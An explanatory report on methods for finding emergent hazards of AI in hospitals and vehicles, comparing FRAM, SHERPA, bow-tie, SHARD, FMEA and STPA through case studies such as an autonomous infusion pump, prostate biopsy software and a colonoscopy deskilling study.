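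This interpretation holds only if the fall was real and the AI caused it, and there are several reasons to doubt that. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. These new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms and still found a fall, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

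Simple deskilling also does not easily explain the bottom row of the table. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. In the Polish clinics, doctors found no more adenomas with the AI than before they had it, and possibly fewer. Perhaps they searched less carefully whether or not the AI was on. A change in the patients would produce the same pattern.

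The decline was also fast. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skills probably didn't change for some unrelated reason, because such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a few months. But that makes it equally surprising that the AI should have eroded their skills in the same few months. A change in attention seems more plausible. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when the AI was helping them. A habit like that could form quickly and carry over to days without the AI, and it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

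In a letter to the journal about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be reallocating their skills. If the AI reliably spots growths, doctors can spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about the growths they find. This becomes dangerous only if a hospital doesn't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Replying to this and other letters, three of the researchers behind the study call it "hypothesis-generating" and ask for proper trials.

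A longer study, by contrast, found no decline in unaided detection over three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre from 2021 to 2023, after it had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without, matched for similar patients. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, while the others showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a "reassuring signal".

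The reassurance may depend on the choice of measure. A letter by other specialists, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the same study found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and found invasive cancer there more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The detection rate would hide this, because an examination counts as a success whether the doctor finds a 3-millimetre adenoma or a 3-centimetre one. The difference in invasive cancer is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the study did not assign patients to rooms at random, and matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded.

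It isn't clear whether AI makes these doctors worse at their job. The Polish result is too fragile to establish deskilling, but it is worrying enough to take seriously. Both studies show that checking for deskilling requires measurements of doctors' unaided work from before the AI arrives, and regular unaided work afterwards. If a hospital switches its AI on everywhere on the same day and has no earlier records, it can't find out later what skills its doctors have lost.

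### Catching a hazard in time

Most evaluations that can catch emergent hazards are slow. The costs in this table come from the studies above where they give a figure.

| Evaluation | Earliest stage | What it costs | Can it catch an emergent hazard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy test or benchmark | Before purchase | Past cases with known answers, and permission to use them (over 18 months of talks in Wales) | No, because it leaves out the staff |
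| Red-teaming | Before purchase | Skilled testers' time | Only if the testers may attack procedures as well as the model |
| Silent running | Before staff see the output | A connection to live data | No, because staff can't adapt to output they don't see |
| Study of people using the AI | In simulation, before use | Dozens of interviews, or sessions in a simulator | Yes, but it gives a poor idea of how often harm will follow |
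| Randomised trial | When use begins | 16 months in Copenhagen, nearly four years in Sweden | Yes, if the hazard appears during the trial and affects only one group |
| Incident reports | After use begins | Little, beyond staff time | Only if somebody notices that something is wrong |
| Long-term monitoring | After use begins, with records from before | Up to three years for colonoscopy | Yes, including slow changes, if someone has chosen the right measure |

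A trial of the scan list would have to be unusually well designed. It would have to compare whole departments or whole weeks, because if the hospital randomised individual scans, every flagged scan that moved forward would push others back, including those in the control group. It would also have to run long enough for the coordinator to learn that unflagged scans are nearly always harmless, because the staff don't start the next-day list until then.

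Monitoring is more promising, but the result depends heavily on what the hospital counts. Suppose it counts urgent scans that wait longer than 12 hours. Once the next-day list applies every day, 10% of urgent scans wait that long. The chance that *n* urgent scans include no such delay is 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 29. With 100 scans a day, two of them urgent, that takes about three weeks. In the early phase, when the list applies only on short-staffed days, 2% of urgent scans wait that long, and the hospital would need 149 urgent scans, or about 15 weeks, to reach the same 5% threshold.

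If it waits for injuries instead, and one delayed patient in ten suffers lasting harm, it needs 299 urgent scans to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury. That takes 30 weeks with the list in daily use, and by then about 30 patients have waited overnight. The injured patient may have arrived with a brain bleed, so the doctors could easily attribute the outcome to bad luck.

Monitoring also won't reveal that the hospital needs to count long waits, because the tool's accuracy and the average wait would both still look good. Someone first has to suspect that an urgent scan might be left overnight, and hazard analysis is meant to identify such possibilities. Even if the hospital counts long waits from the day the list takes full effect, about three patients will have waited overnight before it can count on having seen one case.

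## Do the methods find different hazards? Three analyses of an AI infusion pump

A hospital that needs a hazard analysis before it knows what to monitor can choose between several methods, but the choice matters only if they find different hazards. One English project allows a fairly direct comparison because its team used three methods to study the same technology in the same intensive care unit. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* lists them as FRAM, SHERPA (a method for predicting human error) and SMART (an NHS toolset that uses bow-tie diagrams).

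An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate. Nurses at the Royal Derby Hospital already used "smart" pumps. They programmed the rate, time and dose, and the pump checked these against a library of limits for each drug.

*Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) puts such pumps at level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full autonomy), which it adapts from the scale for self-driving cars. It then describes a hypothetical level 5 pump treating a 68-year-old diabetic patient with sepsis. The pump reads barcodes to check the patient, the nurse, the prescription and the syringe. If everything matches, it programs itself and starts giving insulin without human confirmation. It measures the patient's blood sugar continuously, learns how much insulin the patient needs, and adjusts the rate before blood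 sugar goes out of range.

An AI infusion pump is attractive because it might reduce medication errors. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate of 237 million such errors a year in England, causing over 700 deaths, and errors are especially likely with intravenous drugs.

### SHERPA and bow-tie analysis

SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, comes from the nuclear industry of the 1980s. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024) describe it in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide*. An analyst works with people who do the job to break it down into tasks and then into smaller steps. For each step, they go through a standard list of 24 errors and pick out the credible ones. Nine of the errors concern actions, such as doing the right thing to the wrong object. The others concern checking, finding information, communicating and selecting.

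The team then works out what each error could lead to and which *performance influencing factors* make it more likely. Suppose the step is "put the label on the syringe" and the error is labelling the wrong syringe. The team might find that nurses often prepare two syringes side by side and that colleagues interrupt them. Possible remedies are to prepare one syringe at a time or to buy prelabelled syringes. SHERPA is much like an FMEA of human work, with a ready-made list of failure modes and more attention to the conditions that make them likely.

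It normally has the analyst look first for remedies that reduce reliance on people, and only then for ones that make it easier for people to do the right thing.

A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The event might be that the pump gives more insulin than the guidelines allow, without a doctor's permission. The analyst adds barriers on the left to prevent the event, such as a software check that a doctor has given permission, and barriers on the right to limit the harm, such as an alarm for low blood sugar. The analyst also considers what could weaken each barrier. For example, the alarm is less effective if the nurse has already heard thirty false ones that shift.

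Barriers can be much weaker than a hospital assumes. The NHS Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis how to guide* (2024) cites a study that followed 12 radiotherapy incidents and found that no individual control in the quality assurance programme detected errors as well as the researchers had expected.

English hospitals and their suppliers analyse hazards under two NHS standards. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. A manufacturer must have a process for managing clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The hospital must assess and manage the risks of introducing and using the system. In 2020 HSIB, which then investigated safety problems in English healthcare, said both standards apply to smart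 pumps if health IT helps configure or operate them.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS England says they do not adequately address AI. In 2025 focus groups, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers also found gaps in how the standards handle complex interactions between systems, and wanted stronger monitoring once a system is in use. A consultation on both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. For now, health organisations only have to "have regard to" the standards, but new laws would allow a revised version to bind these organisations and their IT suppliers.

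### What the FRAM study found

The FRAM part of the project is the best documented. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of a unit with 20 beds, usually one nurse per patient, and paper prescriptions. From September 2018 to May 2019, clinicians from the unit with backgrounds in nursing, pharmacy and anaesthesia met about once a month with specialists in safety, IT and human factors. The clinicians demonstrated the pumps, and the team walked through the process twice. The resulting model has 38 functions, from ordering a drug to monitoring its effect. Work varied most in how doctors ordered drugs, how nurses gave them and how nurses checked one another.

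According to the protocol, a doctor writes a prescription and a nurse then gives the drug. But a doctor can't stop to write while giving life support or putting a tube into a large vein, so the doctor tells the nurse what to give and does the paperwork afterwards. If the drug is high-risk, two nurses should hear the order.

Sometimes a nurse acts before there is any order. If an infusion is about to run out while the doctors are busy, the nurse may continue it and expect a new prescription to follow. Either way, the nurse now has the extra job of making sure that somebody writes the prescription.

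The prescriptions vary too, and some contain little more than the word "fluids". A nurse who thinks the missing details matter challenges the doctor. Otherwise, the nurse carries on and fills them in later. The decision depends on the drug, the urgency and whether the doctor is at the next bed or on another ward.

Giving the drugs is also complicated because a very sick patient can be on 10 to 20 infusions at once, with a limited number of lines into the body, and some drugs cannot share a line. Nurses have to decide which infusions take priority. They may run a short infusion before a more important long one, or run it faster than usual to free the line. They sometimes use an access point that shows early signs of infection because delaying an urgent drug would be worse. Furniss and colleagues doubt that anyone could turn these decisions into a fixed rule, since they depend so much on the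 patient and the moment. That is a concern for any plan to program such a rule into a pump.

Finally, a second nurse should check every infusion before it starts, but that nurse often has to leave another patient to do it, which the unit also discourages. So a trainee giving a high-risk drug gets a full check, while an experienced nurse giving a low-risk one may get a quick confirmation, a check after the infusion has started, or none. Either nurse can ask for a more thorough check if they feel uneasy. The two usually check together, which makes the check less independent but gives them a chance to talk about the patient and notice if a colleague is struggling. The imagined pump would do the barcode checks more reliably than a tired nurse, but it could also take away that chance to talk.

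Furniss and colleagues chose not to label these adjustments good or bad. This helps explain why people make them, and staff are probably more willing to describe a skipped check if nobody calls it a violation. But the hospital still has to work out which adjustments to protect and which to stop. The study doesn't measure how often each adjustment occurs or harms a patient.

### A typical finding from each method

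The University of York's guidance from the same project, *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, gives an example of a suitable problem for each method.

| Method | Typical finding | What the analyst examines next | What the analyst is likely to miss or leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRAM | Written prescriptions are rarely complete, although official guidance says they should be | Why doctors and nurses leave details out, and why this usually works | Ordinary slips, which the Derby team excluded |
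| SHERPA | A nurse prints a label and puts it on the wrong syringe | What makes the slip likely, and how to design it out | Technical problems, such as a network failure that cuts the pump off from the health records |
| Bow-tie analysis (SMART) | The pump wrongly assumes it has authority to go outside clinical guidelines | Which barriers would prevent this or limit the harm | Trade-offs in everyday work, and the psychology of errors |

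These are illustrations, and the guidance doesn't count how many hazards each method found or how many they had in common. But they show that the methods direct attention to different places. Of the three findings, only the pump's mistake about its authority requires an autonomous pump. The other two, nurses and doctors mislabelling syringes and leaving prescriptions incomplete, were happening long before AI was considered.

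The older problems still matter with the new pump. If a nurse puts the right drug's label on a syringe that contains the wrong drug, the barcode will match the prescription and the pump will start. The SHERPA analysis reveals this way past the barcode check, which someone who had done only the bow-tie analysis might count as a strong barrier. The error is more likely with drugs that nurses still prepare on the ward than with insulin, which the Derby unit buys in ready-made syringes. An incomplete prescription is also a problem, because a nurse can interpret "fluids" but a pump needs a rate and a dose.

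### From a verbal order to a manual override

The FRAM findings are most clearly useful for deciding what the pump should do when there is no prescription. A designer who had read only the protocol would require an electronic order, which seems sensible because it would stop nurses from giving drugs that nobody had prescribed.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure then collapses. The doctor, who is putting in a line, tells the nurse to start noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. With the old pump, the nurse would start the drug at once. With the new one, the nurse loads the syringe and scans the barcodes, but the pump won't start because it has no electronic order. Either the doctor stops treating the patient to type the order, or the nurse looks for another doctor.

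This is an emergent hazard because the pump meets its specification, the doctor is right to keep treating the patient, and the nurse has followed the instructions. Furniss and colleagues describe a pump of this kind as a "naïve design" that "could be disastrous in urgent cases". A model evaluation would not detect the problem. It could show that the AI controls blood sugar perfectly for thousands of recorded patients, but every test would begin after the pump had started.

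Sujan and colleagues propose a manual override in their paper on the pump. The pump would normally require an electronic order, but a nurse with a verbal order could start the infusion without one. The software would then remind the doctor to complete the order. This would improve on both the strict design and current practice, in which the nurse has to remember to chase the doctor.

An override creates new hazards. If nurses use it every day, it may become a habit, and the order check will then stop few errors. The designers would also have to decide which dose limits apply when the pump has no prescription to compare with the syringe. For high-risk drugs, they could require a second nurse to scan a badge, similar to the unit's existing rule that two nurses should hear the order. But the findings on double-checking show that a second nurse is not always free.

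Whether the override is worthwhile depends on numbers that the FRAM study doesn't provide. Suppose the nurses start 200 infusions a day, 10 of them before an order exists, and 2 of those 10 are urgent. Over 30 days, a pump without an override would hold up 300 infusions, including 60 urgent ones. A pump with an override would let all of them go ahead, but it might also let through, say, one drug a month that nobody had ordered. It would also send the doctors about ten reminders a day, which they might learn to ignore. With these invented figures, few hospitals would choose the pump without an override. If urgent verbal orders came up only once a year, the choice would be much harder.

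### Did FRAM make the difference?

It is tempting to conclude that FRAM found a hazard the other methods would have missed. The project does not establish this.

One reason is that Furniss and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary failure modes, such as skipping a step or doing the right thing to the wrong object, because they thought including these would draw the team back into "find and fix" thinking. The decision is defensible, but it explains part of the gap between the FRAM and SHERPA findings. The FRAM results don't include wrong labels because the team wasn't looking for them, and a different FRAM team might have included them.

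The FRAM team also modelled the unit as it was before any AI arrived. For the compulsory order, this is only a minor weakness, because one can predict the hazard without knowing how nurses would behave around an AI. The hazard arises when a strict software rule is combined with a habit the nurses already have, and an ordinary barcode system with the same rule would cause the same trouble.

Other hazards depend on new behaviour. In one example from Sujan and colleagues' paper on the pump, a patient with sepsis needs tighter blood sugar control than usual, and the pump doesn't detect this. It has managed other patients with sepsis well, so the nurse may trust it and miss the problem. In another example, the pump can't control the patient's blood sugar and has to hand control back to the nurse. If it waits until it has failed, the nurse takes over in a crisis, but if it warns too early, the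 nurse may get many unnecessary alarms. An analyst couldn't observe either problem in a unit where nurses still set the rate themselves.

Analysts can still use a model of current work to decide where to look. Furniss and colleagues mention that when a patient goes for a scan, staff disconnect all but the most critical infusions. If they disconnect the insulin, the patient's blood sugar may rise. A learning pump that did not register the interruption could then overestimate how much insulin the patient needs and give too much afterwards. This example isn't in their paper, but it follows fairly naturally from their description of the work.

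The project has not tested any of these predictions experimentally. According to the Health Research Authority's *Safety assurance of autonomous IV medication management systems (SAM)*, the original plan was to try the safety methods on a prototype running on simulated data. The published analysis of the level 5 pump uses a written scenario instead, and Furniss and colleagues left for future work the question of how new technology affects the nurses' adjustments. A simulated ward would be enough to test the compulsory order. Researchers could give nurses an urgent verbal order and a pump with or without the override, then time how long the drug takes to reach the mannequin.

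The strongest reason for doubt is that the verbal-order finding also appears in an analysis that did not use FRAM. For their paper on the pump, Sujan and colleagues used task analysis, SHERPA and interviews with ten more clinicians. They report that nurses sometimes give a drug without a prescription and ask the doctor for one later, and it is they who propose the override. So an analyst using SHERPA can find this hazard, at least with good interviews. But the clinical team and three of the researchers were the same as in the FRAM study, and they may have carried the finding over. The York guidance acknowledges that comparisons of this kind always have such problems.

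Sujan and Lounsbury's group published a comparison of SHERPA and FRAM in 2024. It involved no AI, but it used both methods to analyse how staff at an English surgical emergency unit respond when a patient gets worse after an operation. Both analyses cover the nurse's regular measurements of pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs.

In the SHERPA table, the failure is that the nurse takes the measurements very late or not at all. The listed causes are workload, staffing and missing equipment, and the remedy is a manageable workload, enough staff and the necessary equipment. The FRAM analysis also describes late measurements, but it gives reasons that a list of errors would be unlikely to suggest. The nurse may not want to wake a sleeping patient, or may be looking after somebody sicker. The FRAM analysis also includes an interaction that the SHERPA table lacks. If nurses raise too many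 unnecessary concerns based on these measurements, doctors respond less to all such concerns.

More thorough measuring could therefore make the unit less safe, and a hospital would want to know that before buying an AI to do the measuring. The finding may not be due entirely to FRAM, though. The same researcher carried out both analyses, and the SHERPA drew on four clinicians, while the FRAM drew on 31 interviews as well as workshops. An analyst who talks to more people is likely to hear more about how the work is really done.

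The two studies suggest that the methods often lead analysts to the same events but to different remedies. An analyst using SHERPA could easily record a drug given before its prescription as an action at the wrong time. The preferred remedy would be to rely less on people, for example by using a pump that will not start without an electronic order. An analyst using FRAM would see the same early dose as an adjustment that keeps urgent patients alive, so the pump has to allow it. Sujan and colleagues used SHERPA and still recommended the override, presumably because they already thought of the nurses' variability as useful. They write in 2024 that the analyst's mindset largely determines how a method works in practice. A hospital with only a SHERPA or bow-tie analysis of its new pump could get some of the benefit of FRAM with little extra work, by asking a few nurses when each proposed safeguard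 would stop them from treating a patient.

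## Where else the methods have been applied to AI

The Derby team analysed an AI pump that existed only on paper, so nobody could check whether the hazards the team predicted would occur. Analysts have a better chance of checking their predictions when the AI is already in use.

### An AI that reads prostate biopsies

To diagnose prostate cancer, a doctor takes several thin cores of tissue with a needle, a laboratory turns them into slides, and a pathologist looks for cancer on each slide. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analyses an AI that helps with the last step. It covers one of the three NHS trusts that were trying out the AI.

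The software, from the company Paige, labels each scanned slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the spot where cancer is most likely, fades out everything except the suspicious tissue, and suggests a Gleason score, the usual grade for how aggressive a prostate cancer looks. The pathologist sees these results only after clicking a button, and always makes the final diagnosis.

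A team of clinicians, AI specialists and safety engineers looked for hazards using SHARD, a version of the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) adapted for computer systems. HAZOP looks for dangerous deviations from what the designers intended. In SHARD, analysts follow each flow of information through the system and ask what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. The team analyzed the clinical work first and then, with help from the laboratory's IT manager, the computer systems that carry the slides.

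The clinical analysis listed eight hazards. Seven are wrong or debatable outputs, such as a missed cancer, a mark on healthy tissue, or a Gleason score that the pathologist disagrees with. The eighth is a late output. In STPA's terms, these are possible causes of a hazard rather than hazards themselves, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal most of them.

The analysis of the computer systems found something more specific to the hospital, which did not want the AI to have access to patients' identities. Its systems therefore strip the identifying data from each slide before sending it to Paige, and match the result to the patient when it comes back. If the matching goes wrong, a pathologist could read a correct result for the wrong patient. A test of the model would not show this, since the model's answer is right for the slide it received. The manufacturer had probably considered mismatches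 in general, according to Jia and colleagues, but it could hardly have listed a privacy step that one hospital added later. (The hospital's IT specialists guarded against the mismatch by giving each patient's results a unique link.)

A mismatch still requires a malfunction, so this is not a purely emergent hazard. A better example comes from an earlier test of the software, which Jia and colleagues mention while discussing misplaced marks. A pathologist had correctly judged a slide cancerous. The AI agreed but marked healthy tissue, and after seeing the mark the pathologist changed the answer to benign. The final answer was wrong even though both had labelled the slide correctly, and an evaluator who scored only the AI's slide labels would have counted the case as a success.

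That happened before Paige added the shading, which shows all the suspicious tissue at once. The team now rates a misplaced mark as negligible, but would raise the rating if pathologists relied on the mark and stopped searching the rest of the slide. The study left over-reliance and under-reliance for later work, so it is not known whether pathologists are doing this. The team also rates late output as negligible, since pathologists can manage without the AI. That could change if the staff reorganised their work around the AI, as happened in the invented scan department.

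Four of the eight hazards later appeared in the hospital, and Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that their analysis works. In one case the AI flagged a benign slide from a patient who had cancer elsewhere in the prostate. In another it marked healthy tissue on a slide that also contained a small cancer, and in a third it suggested a Gleason score of 8 where the pathologist settled on 7. This is weak confirmation, because anyone would expect an imperfect classifier to make such errors. The paper reports no case in which a result reached the wrong patient, and it gives no frequencies for the hazards.

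The paper also concludes that the team found new hazards that nobody could have identified during development, but its comparison with the manufacturer's hazard log supports a more modest claim. Four of the eight hazards are more specific versions of a single log entry about wrong measurement or grading of a cancer. They are useful for training pathologists, but the manufacturer had not overlooked the problem.

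The other two trusts would need their own analyses. One connected the AI to its specimen-tracking system, and the other exported its images daily and uploaded them to the cloud. Pathologists who switch between several programs may have more opportunities to mix up patients, even though all three trusts use the same model.

### A robot that hands over dressings

Few researchers have applied FRAM or Safety-II to clinical AI recently. Searches for the two terms in PubMed's open-access papers found 16 papers from 2024 to 2026, and only one concerns AI. Wider searches would probably find a few more. But *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a study of drug infusions at a veterinary hospital, lists the healthcare topics that others have studied with FRAM, from sepsis to hospital discharge, and AI is not among them.

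The one paper, *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* (Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues, 2026), describes work towards a robot that helps staff change wound dressings. A helper is useful because the person treating the wound must not touch the outside of a sterile package with the same gloves. The researchers observed 28 dressing changes on a surgical ward in Munich, scanning the packaging of everything the staff used and pressing a key whenever somebody made a request or handed something over. They built a FRAM model from these records and then interviewed a medical student, a senior physician and a hygiene expert.

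The written procedure has eight steps, from preparing the materials to throwing away the waste. The work the researchers observed depended much more on things nobody said. The person treating the wound talked to the patient almost constantly, about the wound but also about family and the weather, and rarely asked the assistant for anything. An experienced assistant knew what each stage required and waited beside the bed with it, and many handovers took place in silence. Assistants also avoided asking questions because they didn't want to interrupt.

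An engineer who had read only the procedure might build a robot that waits for spoken orders and asks questions when unsure. In a laboratory test with clear commands, it could fetch the right item every time. On the ward, staff seldom give such orders, so the robot would be left waiting, and its questions would interrupt the treatment.

All three interviewees liked the idea of a robot that offers help without being asked, but the patient is awake and can hear it. If the robot corrects a doctor who has good reason to ignore it, the patient may start to doubt the doctor. The interviewees therefore wanted the robot to make suggestions rather than corrections, and the hygiene expert proposed that it go through the necessary items before anyone approaches the patient. A test of the robot's advice would count each accurate correction as a success, even if it made the patient trust the doctor less.

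That finding came more from the interviews than from FRAM. The FRAM model mainly shows which materials belong together and what the assistant has to know before fetching them. Stabenow and colleagues use it to write requirements for a robot and don't list hazards. Nobody has built the robot, so nobody knows yet whether the requirements would make it safer or more welcome.

### Pictures from text

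Unlike the biopsy software and the dressing robot, which each have one job, a text-to-image system can have thousands of uses, so it is hard to say what harm an analyst should look for. The practitioners in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) liked the structure that FMEA and STPA would bring to their work but worried about such systems. They also noticed that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with an AI.

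Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, dealt with the first worry by choosing three specific situations. In the first, a company prepares the training data. In the second, it combines the model with filters that block unsuitable requests and pictures. In the third, a film-maker uses the finished product to plan a video for a client. The researchers applied both FMEA and STPA to each situation, using workshops with 15 artists, interviews with 8 people who had worked on such systems, and published documents. Each analysis took one researcher 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews.

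The three FMEAs list 47 failure modes and the three STPAs list 47 unsafe control actions, with some overlap. Both methods found a problem with the filter that removes foreign-language text from the training data. It may also remove new English words, which often originate in marginalised groups. The model then never learns those words, and artists from these groups can't get the pictures they ask for. If the specification requires the filter to remove every word not in a certain dictionary, the filter meets its specification. A benchmark would reveal the gap only if its designers knew the missing words and thought to include them.

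Only the STPAs covered relations between teams, where problems can arise even if each team does good work by its own standards. In one unsafe control action, the team responsible for ethics and safety sends its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The product team also adjusts the model without feedback on which pictures the other team's filter blocks, so it may not learn that the model keeps producing them.

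Rismani and colleagues based these findings on an imagined company, though, and assumed how its two teams divide the work. The finding about late requirements also follows almost automatically from the method, because wrong timing is one of STPA's four standard categories. Nearly any organisation in which one team gives requirements to another would get the same finding. To learn whether late requirements matter in practice, a company would have to check when its requirements arrived and what the product team did with them.

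Rismani and colleagues checked their results against published work. Some of the problems they found were already known, such as filters that let sexual images through. This shows that the methods can lead an analyst to real problems, but specialists in the field may well have had these problems in mind from the start. Other problems appeared to be new, and nobody has confirmed them. The researchers acknowledge that predictions of things that haven't happened yet are hard to validate, and that none of the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

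A later paper, *From Silos to Systems* (2024), drew on three case studies of real systems to turn STPA into a guideline for AI called PHASE, and tried it out with students in a graduate course. The students' experience helped improve the instructions, but it can't show whether a company that followed them would have fewer accidents.

### Overtaking on a country road

Unlike the other fields, road traffic has a large stock of accident statistics to compare a model with. In *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021) used FRAM to compare a human driver with an automated car that needs no human to take over. In their scenario, a car follows a slower one at 80 km/h on a straight, dry road and overtakes it while other vehicles approach at 100 km/h.

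The researchers first described the driving task using driving manuals and an existing breakdown of the task, then corrected the description after watching and questioning ten people in a driving simulator. Seven human factors experts reviewed the result. The researchers used a second simulator study with 30 people, along with interviews, to find how much each function varies for the human driver. They had no driving data for the automated car, so they relied on expert judgement. They then scored the couplings with a version of the index by Patriarca and colleagues.

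The human driver did better than the automated car, with 5 highly variable functions against the car's 25. Grabbe and colleagues classed 26% of functions as critical for the automation and 19% for the human. The human's riskiest functions were mostly actions, such as keeping a safe distance, while the automation's were mostly perceiving the situation and deciding what to do. They therefore recommend sharing the driving, with the car controlling speed and distance. A test of how well the car keeps its distance would make it look better than a person, without measuring whether it can tell when overtaking is safe.

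For human drivers, the model agrees fairly well with the accident record. Its variability is highest while the car is passing, which is when 48% of overtaking accidents happen. On rural roads, the most common cause of fatal overtaking accidents is overtaking despite oncoming traffic (42%), and the third most common is a mistake when moving back into the lane (14%). In the model, the functions for these two causes seldom go wrong but affect many other functions when they do. However, the second most common cause, overtaking when the traffic situation is unclear (19%), is not a major risk in the model.

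There was no such check for the automated car. The comparison is between people's measured behaviour and what experts believed about automation in 2021, so the result could reverse if those experts were too pessimistic.

The same group then tested its model's predictions, which is unusual in this literature. In *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022) ran another simulator study and found that the model's predictive validity was "limited". The model would also need adapting for use in different conditions. The researchers suggest using such tests to adjust a FRAM model rather than to prove it right.

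*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* applies a failure-mode method to a hypothetical AI that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. If controllers can't understand the advice in time, they may learn to ignore the AI, or they may follow it without understanding it. As with the alerts in Copenhagen, an analyst can't tell which is more likely without observing real users.

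### A standard for hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives carmakers a formal reason to look for hazards that arise without any component failure. It covers hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", while a separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. The specification may be insufficient because it leaves out a situation the car will meet, or the performance may be insufficient, as when a working camera can't make out a pale lorry against a bright sky.

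Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The car warns inattentive drivers, and if they still don't pay attention, it eventually slows down and locks them out of the system. *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025) followed 14 people with no experience of such systems through their first month using Autopilot. They learned the sequence of warnings and discovered when they could do something else without setting off the next stage.

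Suppose the first reminder comes after 30 seconds (an invented figure). At 110 km/h, the car covers more than 900 metres in that time. A driver who reads messages and touches the wheel at every reminder will never be locked out, but may not be looking when a car ahead brakes. The reminder system would pass a test because the reminders come when they should. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer would also have to ask whether a reminder every 30 seconds is enough to keep drivers watching the road.

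How much of this behaviour the standard covers is debatable. ISO excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The standard's predecessor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), counted reasonably foreseeable misuse as a possible trigger of a hazard. A manufacturer could argue that reading messages at the wheel is abuse because the instructions forbid it. A critic could reply that 14 ordinary drivers found the gaps between warnings within a month, so the manufacturer should have foreseen that drivers would do this.

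ISO 14971 requires makers of medical devices to consider hazards in normal use. ISO 21448 is devoted entirely to such hazards in road vehicles, so a carmaker that follows it must do more than show that every part meets its specification. The standard provides guidance and a framework for the safety argument, but adopting it doesn't prove that a company has found the important hazards. It also excludes established functions, such as airbags, for which engineers already have well-trusted checks. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

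### How much the studies have confirmed

| Study | Method | AI in use? | Real work observed? | Finding that a model test would miss | Confirmed later? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prostate biopsies, Jia and colleagues | SHARD and bow-tie | Yes | Workflow mapped with hospital staff | A correct result could reach the wrong patient | No, only errors in the AI's output |
| Dressing robot, Stabenow and colleagues | FRAM and interviews | No | Yes, 28 dressing changes | Accurate corrections could undermine a patient's trust | No |
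| Text-to-image, Rismani and colleagues | FMEA and STPA | Yes, but the analysis assumes a typical company | No, workshops and interviews | Safety requirements could arrive too late | No, though other findings match known problems |
| Overtaking, Grabbe and colleagues | FRAM | No | Only in a simulator | Automation may keep its distance well but misjudge when to overtake | Partly for human drivers, not for automation |
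| Air traffic advice, *Left shifting analysis* | Failure modes of interactions | No, invented | No | Controllers may ignore the AI or follow it blindly | No |

These studies show that analysts can apply the methods to very different kinds of AI and find plausible hazards outside the model. None of them shows that such a hazard later caused harm, or that removing it prevented any. The Würzburg radiotherapy team still has better evidence of this kind, because it compared its FMEA with a year of recorded irregularities.

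The published record may understate how well the methods work. Rismani and colleagues point out that companies usually keep problems with their internal processes confidential, so some may have confirmed hazards without disclosing them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies FRAM to a coding agent inside an AI company, where confidentiality could be a particular obstacle.

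Of the studies in the table, Jia and colleagues' covered an AI in daily use but did not examine how pathologists respond to it. Stabenow and colleagues studied people closely but had no AI for them to respond to. The NHS laboratory could study pathologists' responses fairly easily, because its software hides the AI's answer until the pathologist clicks the button. If pathologists recorded their own diagnosis before clicking, the hospital could count how often they correct a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer, and how often they change a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

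## When the AI itself behaves variably: a coding agent inside an AI company

Software that reads biopsy slides should always give the same answer for the same slide, but a coding agent may do the same task differently each time. A coding agent is an AI that writes and runs software with little supervision. Its work also depends on the wording of the request and on the existing code. AI companies use these agents on their own software, possibly including the systems that train and test AI models.

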